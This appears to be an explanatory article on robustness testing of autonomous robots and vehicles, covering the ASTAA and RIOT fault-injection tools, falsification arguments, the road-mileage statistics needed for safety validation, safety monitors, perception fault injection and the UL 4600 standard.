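ASTAA is closed-source, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests with the same tool. An error in ASTAA could have produced false bug reports, but this is probably a minor problem because the developers of the tested systems confirmed reported bugs. The sorting of the bugs is harder to check because it relied on the judgment of three people who had worked on the project.

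Most of the systems in the 2018 analysis were prototypes, ranging from components that had worked in a laboratory to complete systems demonstrated in realistic conditions, so finished products might have fewer such faults. The team answers that it also found bugs in mature software libraries. The 2021 results support this answer, since all the systems tested had at least been validated in a simulated or real operating environment.

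Some outside evidence supports the finding that robots often lack input checks. Chur and colleagues describe RVFuzzer, a separate tool that changes the control parameters of robotic vehicles and monitors for unstable movement. It also found missing or faulty checks that led to unsafe motion.

Testing methods would now be easier to compare fairly. *RoboDx* describes RoboBugBench, a collection of 33 real defects in ROS 2 navigation software. Its purpose is to test whether language models can repair the defects, but researchers could also use it to count how many each testing tool finds. Because the defects are already known, researchers could also see which ones a tool misses, which they cannot learn from the ASTAA bug reports.

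## Which faults matter and what the tests show about safety

Developers sometimes dismiss a reported fault by saying that the bad value would never occur in practice. Hutchison and colleagues describe a case in which ASTAA found that a robot arm's software could set the arm's angle to an unlimited negative value, which would let the arm hit the robot's own base. The developers considered the input implausible and ignored the report. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the fault on the real robot, seriously damaging the expensive tool at the end of the arm, and then fixed the software.

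Developers can evidently misjudge which inputs are plausible, but one case doesn't show how often they do. The testers chose to publish this one, and they don't say how many dismissed reports never led to trouble.

Hutchison and colleagues also argue that because most of the faults needed only one bad message, the inputs that trigger them are close to normal traffic and therefore likely to occur in use. This argument is weak because the number of changed fields is a poor predictor of how likely an input is. A position that is wrong by a centimeter and a position of 10¹⁷ meters both differ from the correct message in one field, but only the first is common. To find out whether a fault matters, testers have to look for something outside the robot that can trigger it.

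### From a fault inside a module to its cause outside

Robustness Inside Out Testing (RIOT), the successor to ASTAA, automatically traces a fault inside one module back to an external interface, where input such as a sensor reading or a user's goal enters the system. Koopman led the project, and Wagner worked on it while at NREC. Katz and colleagues demonstrate RIOT's four steps on the Husky rover.

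The first step is to test one module alone with altered recordings, as the ASTAA team often did. Katz and colleagues chose the node that plans and follows the Husky's routes, and one altered recording of a sample run crashed it.

The second step is to find a general rule for when the crash occurs. Delta debugging cut the recording from a few thousand messages to one, an update to the robot's map. Part of the product set method then picked out two fields in that message, *x* and *y*. Testing other values for these fields showed that the node crashed whenever *x* times *y* was negative or very large. This rule is more useful than the single example because an external input may produce other values that fit the rule, even if none can produce the exact values in the example.

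Third, the tool identifies which external inputs affect *x* and *y*. It varies an input, records the two fields, and compares them with their values from runs in which the inputs stayed fixed. The comparison has to be statistical because two runs of a robot are never quite the same. On the Husky, the inputs that had an effect included the measured velocity and the coordinates of the goal. The comparison doesn't give a formula for the effect, so the tool can't calculate which goal would cause a crash.

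It therefore searches for one in the fourth step. An optimization algorithm tries external values, measures how far the resulting *x* and *y* are from satisfying the rule, and adjusts the values to reduce the distance. It found that the node crashed when the goal was in a band along the bottom of the map:

> −100 < goal *x* < 100 and −100 < goal *y* < −80

The result is a log of external inputs that reproduces the crash, and developers can hardly dismiss those inputs as implausible. These goals are ordinary points on the map, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not have contained the combination that causes the crash.

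Katz and colleagues also estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the band, or a chance of about 1 in 26,000 per test. That estimate depends on the range from which the tester draws the goals. The band covers 4,000 square units, so those odds imply that the goals come from a square with sides of about 10,000 units. But the robot will not drive off its map. If the map runs from −100 to 100 in both directions, as the limits of the band suggest, the band covers a tenth of it, and a tester who picked random points on the map would need only about 22 tests for the same 90% chance. The example is therefore good evidence that a dictionary can miss a serious fault, but it gives little reason to think that random testing would miss it too.

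In a footnote, Katz and colleagues explain that no external input can trigger this fault in the Husky's original software. That software contains code for partial map updates but ignores them and sends the complete map instead. The researchers made a minor modification so that the robot would use the updates.

The example therefore illustrates how RIOT works rather than a danger in the Husky. It also shows that an unreachable fault may become reachable, since a minor change elsewhere in the software exposed this one. The software reused on Ariane 5 failed for a similar reason. This gives developers a reason to fix even unreachable faults when the fix is easy.

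A failed search is also weak evidence that a fault is harmless. The statistical comparison may miss a small effect, or the optimization may stop before it finds the right values. Developers can use RIOT to decide which faults to fix first, but its results don't show that the other faults are safe to ignore.

### Wagner's argument from Popper

A robot may still be unsafe after its developers fix every fault found in testing. Wagner discussed what tests can show about safety in a 2015 seminar, and developed the argument with Koopman. The abstract on the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than collect evidence for them. For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

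Wagner argues that safety engineering needs a philosophy based on refutation, in which testers look for the case that proves a safety claim wrong. His argument has three premises. First, autonomous systems rely heavily on induction, or reasoning from observed cases to new ones. A vision system trained on pictures of pedestrians, for example, must recognize pedestrians who were not in the pictures. Second, these systems depend on complex software, where a fault may appear only under a rare combination of conditions. Third, engineers using traditional safety methods try to gather enough confirming evidence, such as a long record of passed tests. Such evidence is weak for autonomous systems because the next case may differ from all the earlier ones in a way that matters.

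Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), an attendee's partly embellished notes on the seminar, adds that software is sensitive to the range of its inputs and not necessarily to how long it runs. For example, the vehicle with no speed limit in reverse could have driven forward for a million miles without revealing the fault, but one fast command in reverse would have exposed it. Running time matters for some faults, such as a program slowly using up its memory.

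The argument works best for claims about what a robot never does. One run at 6 meters per second refutes the claim that a vehicle never exceeds 5. But one crash doesn't refute the claim that a car crashes less often than a human driver, because that claim is statistical. According to a post on Koopman's safety blog, a company whose fleet has an incident has to check whether it is the one in 100 million that the company had allowed for or part of a trend.

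A more serious objection is that attempts at refutation don't yield a failure rate. ASTAA doesn't choose bad values in proportion to how often they occur in use. If 1% of its tests cause a failure, the robot may fail far less often than that on real missions, or more often if its sensors are poor. If no test causes a failure, the testers have learned only that the robot handled those values in those situations. Popper accepted this consequence for science and denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a vehicle on public roads needs some estimate of the probability of a crash.

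### How many miles a car would have to drive

The obvious way to get a failure rate is to drive and count the crashes. In slides for their 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner calculated how much driving this would take, using New York's taxis as the standard. The city's 13,437 taxis each drove about 70,000 miles a year, or 941 million miles in total, and in 2015 they had seven crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That is one critical crash per 134 million miles. If crashes are random and independent, a car exactly as dangerous as a taxi has this chance of driving *t* miles without one:

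> e^(−*t* / 134 million)

For 401.4 million miles, the chance is 5%. A company whose cars drive that far without a critical crash can therefore be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as the taxis. Other levels of confidence need these distances:

| Miles without a critical crash | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 122.8 million | 60% |
| 308.5 million | 90% |
| 401.4 million | 95% |
| 617.1 million | 99% |

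A hundred test cars, each driving as much as a taxi, would need about 57 years to cover the 401 million miles required for 95% confidence. One critical crash during testing would raise the required distance to about 636 million miles. A fleet as large as New York's taxi fleet could drive 401 million miles in about five months, but this would put more than 13,000 unproven cars on the road.

Koopman and Wagner call these distances optimistic because they are correct only if the test driving is representative of real use. A major software update might also mean starting the testing again. The standard, the taxis' crash rate, is rough because it is based on seven crashes. Chance could easily have produced four or ten instead, which would have made the rate one per 235 million or one per 94 million miles. None of this changes the conclusion of Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework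 for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, that road testing alone is unlikely to be a viable way to show that a car is safe.

### Monitors and short emergency maneuvers

The 2016 slides describe a way to avoid most of this driving. Engineers assign all the safety requirements to a monitor, like the one on the Army's APD vehicle, that is separate from the driving software. If the driving software fails, the car stops when it should have kept going, which is inconvenient but, in principle, not dangerous. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor, which is small and uses no machine learning, so they can check it with traditional methods.

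In a 2016 talk, Wagner summed up the idea as "Checking is easier than doing," according to NASA's Autonomy Incubator. For example, planning a path through traffic is hard, but checking whether the planned speed is over the limit is easy.

Shutting down can be dangerous, for example when a car is in the fast lane. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose "safing missions", emergency maneuvers in which a simple backup system takes the car to the side of the road or stops it in its lane. This takes only a few seconds, so the backup doesn't have to be very reliable. A backup that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has about a 1 in 360,000 chance of failing during a particular ten seconds.

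That figure assumes that the backup and the driving software fail independently. If both read the same speed message and neither can handle NaN, one bad value disables both. A monitor can also share this weakness. Design World interviewed Wagner about a robot whose software could lose the marker for the robot itself. Without the marker, the safety systems did not react when the robot came close to something.

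Stress testing does not yield a failure rate, but testers can use it to check whether the car still stops when they send bad values to the driving software, the monitor and the backup together. Koopman and Wagner report that robustness testing can reveal both ordinary bugs and places where a design lacks a backup it needs.

This answers the objection well for dangers that engineers can define in advance, such as excessive speed, but much less well for mistakes in perception. A speed monitor will not stop a car traveling at a legal 25 miles per hour from hitting a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

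### Learned perception and control

ASTAA's dictionary is still useful for testing the ordinary code around a learned component. A tester can send a vision system an image with the wrong dimensions, or send a planner an object whose distance is NaN. The dictionary works because programmers tend to forget the same special cases, but a neural network isn't written case by case, and its mistakes often involve inputs in which every value is valid.

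Edge Case Research's white paper gives a well-known example in which a neural network correctly identifies a school bus in a photograph but misses it after a change too small for a person to see. No single pixel has an exceptional value, so the dictionary would not contain the image and a check for invalid values would not reject it. Rare but natural scenes pose the same problem, such as those with pedestrians in wheelchairs or with canes, which Wagner mentioned to Design World. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights would be an edge case for a robotaxi.

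Safety invariants are also harder to write for perception. An engineer can define "too fast" with a number but can't write a rule that picks out every pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning. Koopman and Wagner point out that the training data take the place of written requirements. According to the white paper, a system's accuracy figures apply only to the data used to test it. Anyone claiming the system is safe would have to argue that its training covered every safety-relevant situation, which may be impossible.

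In the 2016 talk, Wagner described training a second learned system to check the first one's perception. This helps when the two make different mistakes. But the second system also learns from examples, so it may have the same gaps. Engineers also can't check a learned monitor with traditional methods, as they could a simple one.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after perception has gone wrong. They changed the information passing from a simulated car's perception to its control software. This resembles ASTAA's interception testing, but the false information is plausible: a car that isn't there, a real one that is missing, or a position that drifts. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with such errors.

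Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drift in angle each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth type of error, drift in a straight line, brought the cars closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. ASTAA's fixed-value rules could not produce most of these errors. The results come from one type of intersection, so the ranking of the errors could be different on a highway.

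Other researchers inject faults into the computing that runs learned driving software. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) tests a neural-network driver-assistance system by flipping bits (changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse). It searches for the flips that most distort the path the network predicts, instead of using a fixed list of bad values. The 400 simulations cover four situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that combine driving hardware with a simulation. They flip bits in the processors, misalign the sensors and delay the sensors' timestamps. The ASTAA team usually skipped timestamp fields.

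These methods cover faults that a dictionary would miss, but like ASTAA, they measure only how a vehicle copes with an error. How often the error occurs has to be measured separately. Chur and colleagues report that developers typically test a robot's reliability with long simulations, repeated scenarios and real-world trials, often supplemented by fault injection.

### Stress tests as evidence under UL 4600

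A company can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman helped develop UL 4600, a standard for the quality of that argument, published in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that UL 4600 "is not a test" and describes it as the car industry's first standard dedicated to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles.

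UL says its standard, UL 4600, sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and doesn't cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk. A company that includes fault-injection results in its safety case therefore has to explain what they prove. The results could support a claim that the monitor stops the car when the speed reading is NaN, but a claim that the car crashes less often than a taxi would also need evidence from driving.
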